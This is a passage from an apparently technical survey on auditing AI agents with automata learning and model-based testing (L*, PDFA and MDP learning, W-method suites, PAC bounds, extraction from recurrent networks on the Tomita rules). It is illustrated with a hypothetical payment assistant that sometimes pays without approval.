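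If the model is regular, an adapted version of L* always stops and returns the smallest automaton that matches the model up to the chosen intervals. No finite automaton matches a model that is not regular. The guarantee also requires a query that returns the complete next-symbol probabilities and a teacher that answers equivalence queries exactly. An auditor who sees only the agent's text and searches for counterexamples by sampling meets neither requirement.

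The choice of intervals can determine whether a model is regular. Carrasco and colleagues give an example of a model with a single symbol, which it repeats with probability 0.4 or 0.6. The positions where the probability is 0.4 get further and further apart. If the intervals meet at 1/3 and 2/3, both probabilities fall in the middle interval and an automaton needs only one state. If they meet at 1/2, the probabilities fall in different intervals, and the automaton would have to keep track of ever longer gaps, which no finite automaton can do.

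Treating probabilities as the same whenever they differ by at most 0.15 does not solve the problem, because there is no unique way to form groups. For instance, 0.5 matches both 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.4 and 0.6 do not match each other. In the example, a one-state automaton that always gives 0.5 is close enough to the model everywhere, but Carrasco and colleagues prove that a learner cannot find this automaton by sorting histories into finitely many groups whose members all match one another.

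If the last 100,000 tokens fully determine a language model's probabilities, the model has finitely many contexts and is therefore regular for any choice of intervals. Learning is then certain to end, though possibly only after 10^500,000 groups.

The finite-state assumption therefore holds for a small recurrent network, but its hidden values do not give a usable limit *k* on extra states. A reinforcement-learning policy without memory has one state if the auditor feeds it observations directly, because its action depends only on the current observation. If the target includes the simulator, the simulator's states count too. A simulated pole balancing on a cart, described by four 32-bit numbers, can have up to 2^128 states. A deployed language-model agent meets the assumption only if something caps its storage, and the resulting limit on states is far too large to test.

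### Finite inputs and what a mapper does to them

A policy that controls a machine reads measurements with many decimal places, so it needs a mapper, as a language-model agent does. *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems* (2019) uses one for control systems for this reason. But a mapper can make a deterministic policy appear nondeterministic to the learner.

Suppose an agent refuses payments over 1,000 euros, and the mapper maps every amount to the single input "pay". When the learner sends "pay", the mapper might request 300 euros one time and 5,000 the next. The agent pays the first and refuses the second. It has behaved consistently, but the learner gets two different answers to the same sequence. If half of the amounts are over the limit, L* will keep adding states that do not exist, because two rows with ten cells that record these answers match by chance only once in 1,024 cases.

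Always requesting 300 euros would make the answers repeatable, but the model would contain no refusals. Splitting the input into "pay up to 1,000" and "pay over 1,000" is better, but it requires knowing where the limit is. The survey *Model Learning* (2019) describes methods that refine a mapper automatically when it causes contradictory answers, but contradictions will appear only if the auditor varies the amounts. If the agent pays 300 euros and refuses 5,000, and there is only one limit in between, the auditor can find that limit to the nearest euro with 13 more requests.

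For some rules, no simple split of the inputs works. If the limit of 1,000 euros applies to the day's total, two payments of 300 euros go through, but the second of two payments of 600 euros does not. The mapper translates both sequences as "pay up to 1,000, pay up to 1,000". To tell them apart, it would have to add up the amounts itself, and its memory would then become part of the learned model. *Automata Learning for Automated Test Generation of Real Time Localization Systems* (2021) cautions that it is unclear whether a system has a valid automaton once a mapper has simplified it.

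Small technical choices can also change what is learned. In *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) learned automata from GPT-2, an early language model, to see which professions it associated with men and women. The automata's symbols were words such as "medicine", which a tokenizer converted into tokens, the units of text the model processes. One setting determined whether the tokenizer put a space before each word. "Medicine" was a single token with the space, but became "med", "ic" and "ine" without it. Changing this setting considerably changed the probabilities learned from the same model.

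The learned model therefore describes the agent and the mapper together, which Frohme calls the "(abstracted) target system". At best, for every sequence of symbols, the model correctly predicts how the mapper will translate the agent's replies to the messages that the mapper selects. A mapper that looks for the word "approval", for example, might wrongly record "ask" for the reply "I have paid this without waiting for approval".

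Only a small recurrent network that reads symbols from a short list meets this assumption without a mapper. For a policy in a simulator, the auditor can divide measurements into ranges, but a single range may include values that the policy responds to differently. For example, the policy may push a cart left at 4 centimetres and right at 6, and a range from 0 to 10 would treat both positions as the same input. A deployed language-model agent always needs a mapper, and the mapper covers a tiny share of the messages that users can send.

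### Repeatable answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

In practice, a neural policy often does not meet these assumptions. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times, with a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed. On some of the eight tasks, accuracy varied between runs by up to 15 per cent. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the same result in all ten runs when the prompt included a few worked examples.

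| Task | Same answer in all ten runs | Identical text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 99.6% of questions | 46.0% |
| Logical deduction | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A mapper that records only the chosen answer removes much of the variation in the first two tasks, but not in the third. Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs tended to be less stable, so agents that write long plans before they act may be less stable too.

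Later measurements gave similar results. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when the same prompt was repeated at temperature zero, the share of distinct outputs was about 24 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for a small Llama model. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that users cannot set the temperature for GPT-5. In three runs of the same task, GPT-5's overall success rate stayed close to 96 per cent, but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements.

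The likely cause is how providers run the models. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In common 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A busy server processes several users' requests together, which can change that order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the text then continues from a different token. Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the commercial services, but when they ran one of the five models on their own hardware without such optimisations, its answers were fully repeatable.

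Even rare variation in an agent's answers can cause many errors for a learner. With 100 states and ten inputs, the L* table has 109,000 cells. If one answer in 100 is wrong, roughly 1,090 of those cells will be wrong, and each can create a false state. Asking every query seven times and taking the majority answer reduces the expected number of wrong cells to 0.04 if the errors are independent, but raises the number of answers needed to about 763,000. If the agent has no clear majority answer, the auditor needs methods designed for targets that behave randomly.

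An auditor can make a small recurrent network repeatable by running it on one machine with a fixed order of operations. A policy in a simulator can also be made repeatable if it always takes its highest-scoring action and the simulator starts from a fixed random seed, but the result then holds only for that seed. Deployed language-model agents generally do not meet the repeatability assumption, and the auditor should repeat some queries before learning begins to measure how much the answers vary.

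### A reliable reset

For a language model without tools, opening a new conversation may be enough to restore the start state. But an agent can carry information into the new conversation through its notes, the systems its tools have changed, and the outside world.

Notes are the simplest case. Suppose the faulty payment assistant saves its count of cancelled requests in the customer's file, and starting a new conversation does not erase the file. The auditor runs the query *request, cancel* three times, each in a new conversation, and then runs *request* in a fourth. The assistant pays immediately, without approval. This payment resets the count to zero, so when the auditor repeats the fourth query to confirm the violation, the assistant correctly asks for approval. The auditor may well dismiss a real fault as noise.

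Even if the agent remembers nothing between runs, one run can change how its tools respond in the next. In the first run, the assistant pays invoice 4417. In the second, the bank's system reports that the invoice is already paid, so the same three messages lead to a different outcome. The auditor could cancel the payment in a test account, but nobody can take back an email the agent has sent to a customer.

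Live web content changes without any action by the agent or the auditor. If the agent looks up exchange rates and refuses payments over 1,000 euros, it will pay a 1,080-dollar invoice when a dollar costs 0.92 euros and refuse it when a dollar costs 0.93 euros. Resetting the agent does not restore the earlier rate.

The auditor can fix this by resetting the agent's surroundings too. Before each query, the auditor can restore a saved copy of the agent's files, replace the bank with a simulation, and supply recorded web pages and a fixed clock. The result then applies to the agent in that test environment. It does not show what the agent does when a web page contains something new, unless the auditor makes the page's content one of the inputs. To check that the reset works, the auditor can repeat a fixed query at random points between other tests. If the answer changes, either some state survived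 the reset or the agent's answers are not repeatable. Some state may still survive even if the answer stays the same, because this query may not reveal it.

Restoring a small recurrent network's initial hidden values resets it exactly. Simulators usually have a reset command, which is reliable if it restores every variable, including the random number generator and any memory in the policy. An agent working with live accounts and web pages has no reliable reset, but a copy of it in a closed test environment can have one.

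### A target that does not change

The auditor can check whether a network or policy stored in a file has changed by comparing the file's hash before and after the tests. The simulator needs the same check, and training has to stop before the audit begins.

The provider of a deployed agent can replace the model, edit its standing instructions or update a tool while the tests are running. The earlier suite for three extra states takes 129 days, which leaves plenty of time for such a change. The auditor should ask for a fixed version of every component. If that is impossible, rerunning old queries offers some protection. When answers are otherwise repeatable, 461 randomly chosen reruns have a 99 per cent chance of detecting a change that affects at least one per cent of the old queries. A smaller change could go unnoticed, and the learned model would then combine the behaviour of two different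 agents.

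## What carries over when the agent's answers are random?

Taking the majority answer over repeated runs removes noise, but it also hides rare behaviour. Suppose the payment assistant pays without approval one time in ten and otherwise asks for approval. An auditor who repeats the query seven times and keeps the majority answer will record "ask" 99.7 per cent of the time. To learn how often the assistant pays without approval, the auditor needs a model with probabilities, and the guarantees for such models are weaker than those for Mealy machines.

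### When the output reveals the next state

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a state machine in which an input leads to a next state with fixed probabilities. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) adapted Angluin's algorithm to *labelled* MDPs, in which every state has one output that the auditor sees when the machine enters it. In the paper's example, a faulty coffee machine takes a coin and, when the button is pressed, gives coffee with probability 0.8. Otherwise it returns to its start state and the coin is lost.

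Their method requires the MDP to be *deterministic*, which here means that the current state, the input and the output together determine the next state. An input can still lead randomly to one of several states, but those states must have different outputs. An observer who has recorded all inputs and outputs therefore always knows which state the MDP is in.

Suppose the payment assistant responds to *approve* by paying nine times out of ten and asking again otherwise. This meets the condition because "pay" means the assistant is now idle and "ask" means it is still waiting.

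Suppose instead that one cancellation in ten fails. The assistant does nothing visible either way, but after a failed cancellation it is still waiting and will pay if someone sends *approve*. After a request, *approve* therefore triggers a payment with probability 0.1 if there has been one cancellation, 0.01 after two in a row, and 0.001 after three. A deterministic MDP would need a new state for every additional cancellation, so no finite one describes this assistant exactly, although it has only two internal states. After enough cancellations, a learner working from samples will no longer distinguish the assistant from an idle one, and its model will omit the remaining chance that the assistant pays a cancelled request.

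An auditor can sometimes restore the condition by making more of the state visible, for example by having the mapper report the list of open requests after each input. Tappler and colleagues similarly modelled a protocol in which two processes toss coins to reach agreement, and had to include the state of the coins in the output before a deterministic MDP could describe the protocol.

For a language model without tools, the condition would hold if the learner saw the model's whole context, since the context determines the probabilities of the next reply. A mapper that reduces each reply to "ask" or "pay" can break the condition, because two replies recorded as "ask" may contain different text and so lead to different probabilities for later replies.

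### Learning with exact probabilities

Tappler and colleagues start with an idealised algorithm in which the learner can ask *output distribution queries*. Each query gives a history and one further input, and the teacher returns the exact probability of every possible output. The main rows of the table for the assistant that sometimes asks again after *approve* are shown below. In cells without a number, the output is certain.

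| History, with outputs | Last output | request | approve | cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | nothing | ask | nothing | nothing |
| request (ask) | ask | ask | pay 0.9, ask 0.1 | nothing |
| request (ask), approve (pay) | pay | ask | nothing | nothing |

Histories now include outputs, because the same inputs can lead to different states. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same output and their rows have the same probabilities in each column. The first and third rows have the same cells but different last outputs, so the labelled MDP has three states.

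A counterexample is a sequence after which the hypothesis and the target have different output probabilities. As in ordinary L*, each counterexample adds at least one state. The algorithm stops with the smallest MDP that gives the same probabilities as the target after every sequence. The proof still requires a correct answer to the equivalence query, and now also requires exact probabilities.

The closest thing to such a teacher is a language model whose provider reveals the probability of each possible next token. *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) describes QuaNT, an algorithm for this kind of access. It learns a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), which has next-symbol probabilities for each state. Like Carrasco and colleagues' algorithm, QuaNT treats probabilities in the same interval as equal and needs correct answers to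 equivalence queries. With 100 equal intervals, no next-symbol probability in the finished model is off by more than 0.01.

That margin still matters for rare events because probabilities of 0.005 and zero fall into the same interval. A correct result may therefore leave out a payment that happens once in 200 cases. An agent's action usually consists of many tokens, so to get the probability of a payment from token probabilities, the auditor would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that end in a payment.

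### Learning from samples

When the auditor can only run the agent, the table contains counts instead of probabilities. After 1,000 runs of *request, approve*, a cell might contain 903 payments and 97 repeated questions. Counts for two histories will almost never match exactly, even if both lead to the same state, so the learner needs a statistical test.

Tappler and colleagues use one based on *Hoeffding's bound*, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. If the auditor has observed the next output *n₁* times after one history and *n₂* times after the other, the test declares them different when the frequencies of some output differ by more than

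(√(1/*n₁*) + √(1/*n₂*)) × √(½ ln(2/*α*)).

The number *α* controls how often the test raises a false alarm. With *α* = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, the test can detect the following differences.

| Observations after each history | Smallest difference that counts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 0.0086 |

The Hoeffding test needs 100 times as many observations to detect a difference one-tenth the size. In an example from Muškardin, a coffee machine fails 7 times in 154 attempts after one history and 16 times in 81 attempts after another. The Hoeffding test treats the two histories as the same state, even though the failure rates are about 5 and 20 per cent. The χ² test, which compares all the outputs in a cell at once, would separate them. In Muškardin's experiments on two network protocols, however, the χ² test gave more variable results,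 and the Hoeffding test tended to give slightly lower errors.

Tappler and colleagues add a second rule. Once the auditor has enough data on two histories, they also count as different if some output has followed one but never the other. This makes the learner more sensitive to rare faults, since a single unapproved payment can be enough to create a new state. It also makes the learner add states that the agent does not have. Suppose two histories lead to the same state, and that state produces a payment once in 1,000 times. After 300 observations of each history, there is a 38 per cent chance that exactly one of them has shown a payment.

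Grouping histories into states raises the same problem as treating probabilities as equal within a tolerance. A history can be compatible with two others that are not compatible with each other, so the learner needs a rule for forming groups. It takes the history with the most data, groups it with every compatible history, and repeats this with the remaining histories. A history that is compatible with several groups joins the one whose main history has the most data, which may be the wrong group.

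The rest of the algorithm is designed to reduce this ambiguity. If the learner has too little data about a transition, it sends that transition to a placeholder state called "chaos" and keeps sampling until no path leads there. It directs new runs towards histories it has rarely seen. To find counterexamples, it walks through the hypothesis towards randomly chosen states, mixes in random inputs, and checks for outputs that the hypothesis rules out. It also checks the hypothesis against all the data so far. Learning stops when nearly every history is compatible with only one group and a minimum number of rounds has passed, or when the budget runs out.

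### What is proved about the sampled model

The theorem for the sampling version applies to a learner that never stops. With probability one, the learner has the correct states and transitions from some point on, and its estimated probabilities converge to the true ones. The target must be a finite, deterministic MDP with a reliable reset.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that the learner eventually stops making mistakes about which histories belong together. Tappler and colleagues achieve this by lowering *α* faster than the inverse square of the number of samples. The chance of a mistake then shrinks so quickly that only finitely many rounds of an infinite run contain one.

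The learner also has to find every counterexample. If it chooses inputs at random, every possible sequence has some chance of occurring. If the MDP has *n* states and a wrong hypothesis has at most *n* states, the two differ after some sequence of at most *n*² + 1 inputs. The learner will eventually observe such a sequence often enough to notice the difference.

The auditor cannot tell from the theorem when the last mistake has occurred. The theorem also doesn't bound the model's error after 10,000 runs, or even ten million. The same is true of an L* learner that tries all sequences in order of length. Muškardin gives no bound on the resources a complete run needs, because a heuristic determines when it stops.

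In their experiments, Tappler and colleagues also departed from the theorem by keeping *α* fixed at 0.05, because the learner performed better that way. The proof requires *α* to shrink, so the evidence for their models' accuracy is empirical.

### How accurate the learned models were

The first test was a simulated robot that moves across a grid of tiles and sometimes slips to a neighbouring tile. The robot reports only the terrain it stands on. After 391,530 runs, the learner had found all 35 states of the true model. In the true model, the best strategy reaches the goal within 11 steps with probability 0.962, and the learned model gave 0.965.

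Tappler and colleagues compared this with *IOAlergia*, a passive method that builds a model from existing logs. It arranges the logged runs as a tree and counts how many runs follow each branch. Starting from the root, it merges two nodes if they have the same output and the Hoeffding test finds no difference in what follows them. Its predecessor *Alergia*, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, does the same for systems without inputs. Given about as much data from random runs, IOAlergia found 21 states on the grid and estimated the chance of reaching the goal at 0.231. Random inputs seldom take the robot far from its starting point, and a passive method cannot collect more data about the distant tiles.

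The active learner has a milder form of the same problem. It found 163 of the coin-tossing protocol's 272 states. The protocol's two processes are supposed to agree, but under the worst ordering of their steps they finish in disagreement with probability 0.107. In both learned models this probability is zero. Within 40 steps, the worst-case probability is only 0.0017, so the learner's runs hardly ever reached disagreement.

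A learned model can have the correct number of states and still be wrong. On a simulated slot machine with 109 states, the learner found all 109 after 1.6 million runs. With a stricter stopping rule, it used 7.5 million runs and found the same number of states, but the model's probabilities were clearly more accurate. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some transitions in the first model led to the wrong states.

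Muškardin's 2024 thesis reduced the number of runs considerably. Its algorithm learns *stochastic Mealy machines*, in which outputs belong to transitions instead of states. The payment assistant that sometimes asks again then needs only two states, because it no longer matters whether it became idle by paying or by doing nothing. The algorithm also chooses its runs differently and stops when the share of unambiguous histories no longer rises. The table compares this algorithm with the 2019 algorithm and with IOAlergia, which received as many runs as the 2019 algorithm. The error is the absolute difference between a property's probability in the learned model and in the true one, averaged over several properties, such as reaching a crash within a given number of steps.

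| Target | Runs, new algorithm | Runs, 2019 algorithm and IOAlergia | Error, new | Error, 2019 | Error, IOAlergia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth device | 35,605 | 317,446 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.10 |
| TCP | 54,514 | 279,423 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.19 |
| MQTT | 39,904 | 300,500 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 72-state grid | 113,690 | 515,950 | 0.04 | 0.069 | 0.163 |
| Slot machine | 622,285 | 1,567,487 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.35 |

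The error figures for the grid are doubtful. Elsewhere the thesis lists the new algorithm's errors on four properties of this grid, and they average about 0.006, not 0.04. The results published by Tappler and colleagues average about 0.009 for the 2019 algorithm, not 0.069, and about 0.66 for IOAlergia. The ranking is the same with either set of figures.

At ten seconds per run, learning the Bluetooth model would take about four days instead of 37. The improved algorithm reduced the number of runs to 94,525, and switching from MDPs to stochastic Mealy machines reduced it further. On the slot machine, however, the same switch raised the number of runs from 456,243 to 622,285. Muškardin attributes this to the slot machine's MDP, which is only slightly larger than its stochastic Mealy machine and has many states that can be told apart by their outputs alone.

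These results come from targets that suit the method, since all of them are finite and deterministic in the required sense. The Bluetooth, TCP and MQTT targets are simulations, made by adding a chance of crashing to randomly chosen transitions in deterministic models learned from real implementations. Muškardin could measure the error only because the true model was known. An average error of 0.011 is small compared with the probability of a crash that happens in 20 per cent of runs, but it is 11 times the probability of a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

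### What it costs to be sure of one probability

An auditor who wants a guarantee for a single number can leave learning aside and repeat one test. Suppose the question is how often the assistant pays when someone sends *request, approve*. To estimate this probability to within a chosen margin, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, it is enough to make

ln(2/δ) / (2 × margin²)

independent runs. For a margin of 0.01 and 99.5 per cent confidence, this comes to 29,958 runs, or about three and a half days at ten seconds each. Muškardin used the same margin and confidence to estimate probabilities by simulating the models, where a run costs almost nothing. A margin of 0.001 would take 100 times as many runs, which for the agent means almost a year.

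In its compact form, the 72-state grid has 42 states and four inputs. The learner took 762,338 steps, which is about 4,500 observations for each combination of state and input if they are spread evenly. With that many observations, the bound guarantees at 95 per cent confidence only that each estimated probability is within 0.02 of the true one, and even that assumes the learner has identified the states correctly. The four measured errors were smaller than 0.02, but an auditor without the true model could not have known that.

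Seeing a rare fault once takes fewer runs than measuring how often it occurs. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 runs of a particular sequence, 2,995 runs of that sequence give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Those runs take a little over eight hours.

The auditor doesn't know in advance which sequence to repeat, so has to repeat the whole suite. Suppose that after three cancelled requests, the faulty payment assistant pays without approval only once in 1,000 times. The complete suite for *k* = 5 has 1,215 runs, includes the sequence that exposes the fault, and takes less than three and a half hours to run once. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the payment, the auditor has to run the suite 2,995 times, which takes 421 days. Drawing random sequences of seven inputs would take about 6.6 million runs, or two years, for the same chance.

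More runs are needed when the agent's answers on the way to the fault are random. Muškardin notes that a particular path through eight steps, each with two equally likely outputs, occurs on average once in 256 attempts. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to answer each of the first three requests with a request for approval or a clarifying question, and the fault appears only after three requests for approval. One attempt in eight then reaches the right state, so testing takes about 24,000 runs instead of 2,995.

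For the same reason, Rivest and Schapire's way of processing counterexamples works well for deterministic targets but poorly here. It saves queries by examining one long sequence closely, but each comparison now takes many repetitions of that sequence. On the slot machine, it took nearly twice as many runs in total as Angluin's original method, which adds every prefix of the counterexample to the table.

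### Complete suites beyond deterministic machines

Testing theory has completeness theorems for machines that are not deterministic. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to what they call *effectful* automata and derive complete test suites for two kinds of these automata.

The first kind is the *nondeterministic automaton*, which can have several next states for the same input. It accepts a sequence if at least one path ends in an accepting state. For example, a deterministic machine that accepts sequences of *a* and *b* whose third letter from the end is *a* needs eight states, because its state has to record the last three letters. A nondeterministic machine needs only four, because at each *a* it can start a separate path that accepts if exactly two more letters follow. If the *a* must be tenth from the end, the deterministic machine needs 1,024 states and the nondeterministic one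 needs 11.

This compactness also makes the test suite smaller. After reading a sequence, a nondeterministic automaton may be in any of a set of states. The tester does not need a separate access sequence for each set, because some sets are unions of others. In the example, four access sequences (the empty one, *a*, *ab* and *abb*) cover all eight sets that can occur. Following each with at most one free input and then one of four endings gives a suite of 24 distinct sequences.

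The second kind is the *weighted automaton* over the integers, which assigns a whole number to each sequence by multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products. In Kocsis and colleagues' example, the value is zero unless the third letter from the end is *a*, and it doubles for every *a* before that one. Here the tester can combine known configurations by addition, subtraction and multiplication, and 24 sequences are again enough.

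The theorem has three requirements:

- No two different sets of states in the specification, or weighted combinations of them, may behave alike on all sequences.
- The target must belong to a fault domain that depends on the access sequences. When the tester extends these by at most *k* inputs, they must reach enough of the target for unions or weighted combinations to produce everything else it can reach. This resembles the closeness assumption for Mealy machines, and an auditor has the same difficulty in justifying it.
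- Each test must have one exact answer. For a nondeterministic automaton, this is whether *any* path accepts. For a weighted one, it is the total over all paths.

A single run of an agent shows only one path. If the agent pays in that run, the auditor knows that a payment is possible, but the auditor learns little from a run without one. Kocsis and colleagues contrast their setting with earlier work by Alexandre Petrenko and Nina Yevtushenko, in which each run may produce a different output and the tester may have to repeat a test.

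The number of repetitions needed depends on another assumption, which is how often a sequence that can end in acceptance does so. Suppose it does so in at least one per cent of runs. If the auditor runs each of the 24 tests 775 times, or 18,600 runs in total, all 24 answers will be right with 99 per cent probability. If acceptance can be rarer than one per cent, 775 runs per test are too few to support that claim.

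Output probabilities are harder still to test. Kocsis and colleagues note that their method also covers probabilistic automata in principle, but the theorem requires the exact output distribution for each test, and sampling gives only an approximation. Accepting every result within 0.01 of the specification does not restore the guarantee, because small deviations add up. An agent with a 0.01 probability of error at each step can stay within that margin on short tests, yet make at least one error in 63 per cent of 100-step sessions.

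Sampling could recover the exact probabilities if the auditor knew that only certain values were possible. If every test probability were a multiple of 0.1, an estimate within 0.05 would identify the right one. About 1,700 runs of each of the 24 tests would then identify all the probabilities with 99 per cent confidence, and the theorem would apply with the same confidence. This assumption might be realistic for a protocol that tosses fair coins a fixed number of times, but the probabilities of a trained network can take practically any value.

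### PAC guarantees and distinguishable states

Unlike the convergence theorem, PAC results for probabilistic automata give a number of samples that is enough. According to *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025), Alexander Clark and Franck Thollard made the main advance in 2004, when they proved that a learner can efficiently find an approximately correct PDFA from random samples. The number of samples, however, depends on how different the automaton's states are.

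*Distinguishability* measures this difference. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021) defines it for systems with inputs whose behaviour depends on the past through a finite-state machine. Suppose a system has distinguishability μ, and inputs are chosen uniformly at random after two different histories. Either every continuation has the same probability after both histories, or some continuation has probabilities that differ by more than μ. The resources needed to learn the system grow as a power of 1/μ.

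For the deterministic faulty payment assistant, the hardest states to separate are idle-0 and idle-1. Random inputs produce the five-input sequence that distinguishes them once in 243 attempts, so μ is about 0.004. If the assistant pays only once in every 1,000 times the count reaches three, μ falls to about 0.000004. For the eight-digit combination lock, μ is one in ten million. The PAC theorem covers all three systems, but for the lock it requires more samples than anyone could collect in practice.

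A learner that picks its own inputs can do better once a counterexample shows which continuation to try. For the deterministic assistant, running the right five inputs once after each history separates the two states. Without a counterexample, the learner has no way to choose that continuation over the other 242 sequences of five inputs.

The 2021 work also uses other parameters, including the number of states and how likely random inputs are to reach each of them. It proves that no algorithm can drop any of these parameters and remain efficient, assuming that *noisy parity* is hard to learn, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. In that problem, the learner sees random bit strings, each labelled by whether a hidden selection of its bits contains an odd number of ones, and must find the selection even though some labels are wrong. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed a similar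 result for targets without any randomness. Learning deterministic automata efficiently from random samples alone, whatever their distribution, would break several cryptographic assumptions.

An auditor using these PAC results must therefore supply a lower limit on μ, much as the W-method requires an upper limit *k* on extra states. Running the agent can reveal that two histories lead to different states, but it cannot rule out further states that differ by less than the samples can detect.

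## What happened when automata were extracted from trained networks?

A small recurrent network on the auditor's own computer comes closest to meeting the classical assumptions, so researchers have used such networks to test how well L* works on trained systems. They usually train the network on a simple rule about which strings of symbols to accept. Since they know the rule, they can tell whether a surprising answer is an error in the learned automaton or in the network.

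Output queries are easy to answer because the experimenter only has to feed the network a string and record "accept" or "reject". The equivalence query is harder, and three groups have each replaced it with a different check.

### Three substitutes for the equivalence query

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes a method that examines the network's internal state. It divides the space of possible hidden values into regions and treats each region as one state of a second, coarser automaton. It then steps through this automaton and the L* hypothesis in parallel.

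If two paths end in the same region but in different states of the hypothesis, one of the two automata must be wrong. To find out which, the method takes a string that should separate the two paths according to the hypothesis, and queries the network on each path followed by that string. If the hypothesis is wrong, L* receives a counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits the region and starts the walk again. The check accepts the hypothesis when a walk ends without a conflict.

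The walk continues only from the first set of hidden values it finds in each region, so it can stop too early. Suppose the faulty payment assistant is a recurrent network, and the regions separate idle from waiting but put idle-0 and idle-1 together. After *request, cancel*, the walk is back in a region it has already explored, and the hypothesis is back in idle. There is no conflict, so the check accepts the two-state model without trying a second cancelled request.

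Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either one matches the network. To avoid accepting tiny models, they make the first split along up to ten of the hidden values, which can create up to 1,024 regions. In 54 experiments with randomly generated rules, the check accepted the intended automaton 36 times. It once accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

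In *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, Mayr and Yovine (2018) use only the network's answers and replace the equivalence query with Angluin's random samples. A model that passes this random check has a PAC guarantee, which still allows errors on rare strings. They also cap the size of the model and the length of the strings, because learning might otherwise never end. If a run stops at a cap, the model has not passed the check and has no guarantee.

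Muškardin and three co-authors proposed the third check in 2022. It also relies only on the network's answers, but it uses the current hypothesis to choose tests, mainly by the randomised W-method. Acceptance means only that the tests found no difference between the hypothesis and the network. It gives no PAC guarantee, because the distribution of tests changes with every hypothesis. The tests can also miss a fault that appears only after a long and unlikely sequence from the known states.

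### Seven rules about zeros and ones

Muškardin compared the three checks on the Tomita languages, seven rules about strings of zeros and ones that have served as a benchmark since 1982. None of them needs an automaton with more than five states. The networks had two layers of 50 nodes, and Muškardin trained them until they classified every training and validation string correctly. Muškardin then ran L* with each check for up to 500 seconds.

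The table shows the number of states in each final model. The textbook automaton is the smallest one that follows the rule exactly.

| Rule for accepting a string | Textbook automaton | Check inside the network | PAC sampling | Model-guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only 1s | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2. "10" repeated any number of times | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3. No odd-length run of 1s with an odd-length run of 0s anywhere after it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
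| 4. Never three 0s in a row | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6. The number of 0s minus the number of 1s is divisible by three | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7. Some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, with any of these groups optional | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

The network trained on the third rule, Tomita 3, misclassified some strings that only the model-guided tests found. It had made no mistakes on its training or validation data, and the first two checks had both accepted the five-state textbook automaton. Without the model-guided tests, an auditor could reasonably have concluded that the network had learned the rule. When L* processed the counterexamples, its next two hypotheses had 60 and 350 states, and the run in the table reached 3,945 states.

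Since L* adds no needless states, the network distinguishes at least that many histories. Muškardin reports that all seven networks followed their rules very accurately on strings up to the length of the training data. Tests limited to those lengths would therefore have been unlikely to expose the errors.

Every counterexample adds states, so a model's size reflects how many differences from the network the checks have found. Muškardin therefore treats a larger model as more accurate, but a large unfinished model can still predict badly. Weiss and colleagues extracted a 134-state automaton from a network that recognises email addresses, and it did little better than chance on the network's own training data. The models in the table with thousands of states may also be unfinished because of the time limit.

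The check inside the network found far more than PAC sampling for rule 6, and less for rules 1, 2, 5 and 7. For rule 7 it accepted a two-state model, which has fewer states than even the textbook automaton. All three checks agreed only for rule 4, and their agreement does not prove that the four-state model is correct.

### How many tests refute an accepted model?

In a further run on a Tomita 3 network, Muškardin counted how many tests it took to refute each hypothesis.

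| Round | States, PAC sampling | Tests to refute | States, model-guided | Tests to refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 33,929 | 5 | 1,428 |
| 4 | 21 | 20,143 | 26 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 | 30,111 | 39 | 124 |
| 6 | 46 | accepted | 257 | 12 |
| 7 | | | 291 | 4 |
| 8 | | | 316 | 9 |
| 9 | | | 346 | 13 |
| 10 | | | 431 | run ended |

Both methods reached the textbook automaton after a few tests, then needed far more to refute it. Random sampling succeeded this time, but only after 33,929 tests. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, Angluin's formula requires 6,685 tests in the third round, so a tester using those settings would have stopped and accepted the five-state model. The certificate would probably have been correct, because one counterexample in 33,929 random strings suggests that the model and the network disagree on about 0.003 per cent of them, well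 below the 0.1 per cent that ε allows. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single counterexample.

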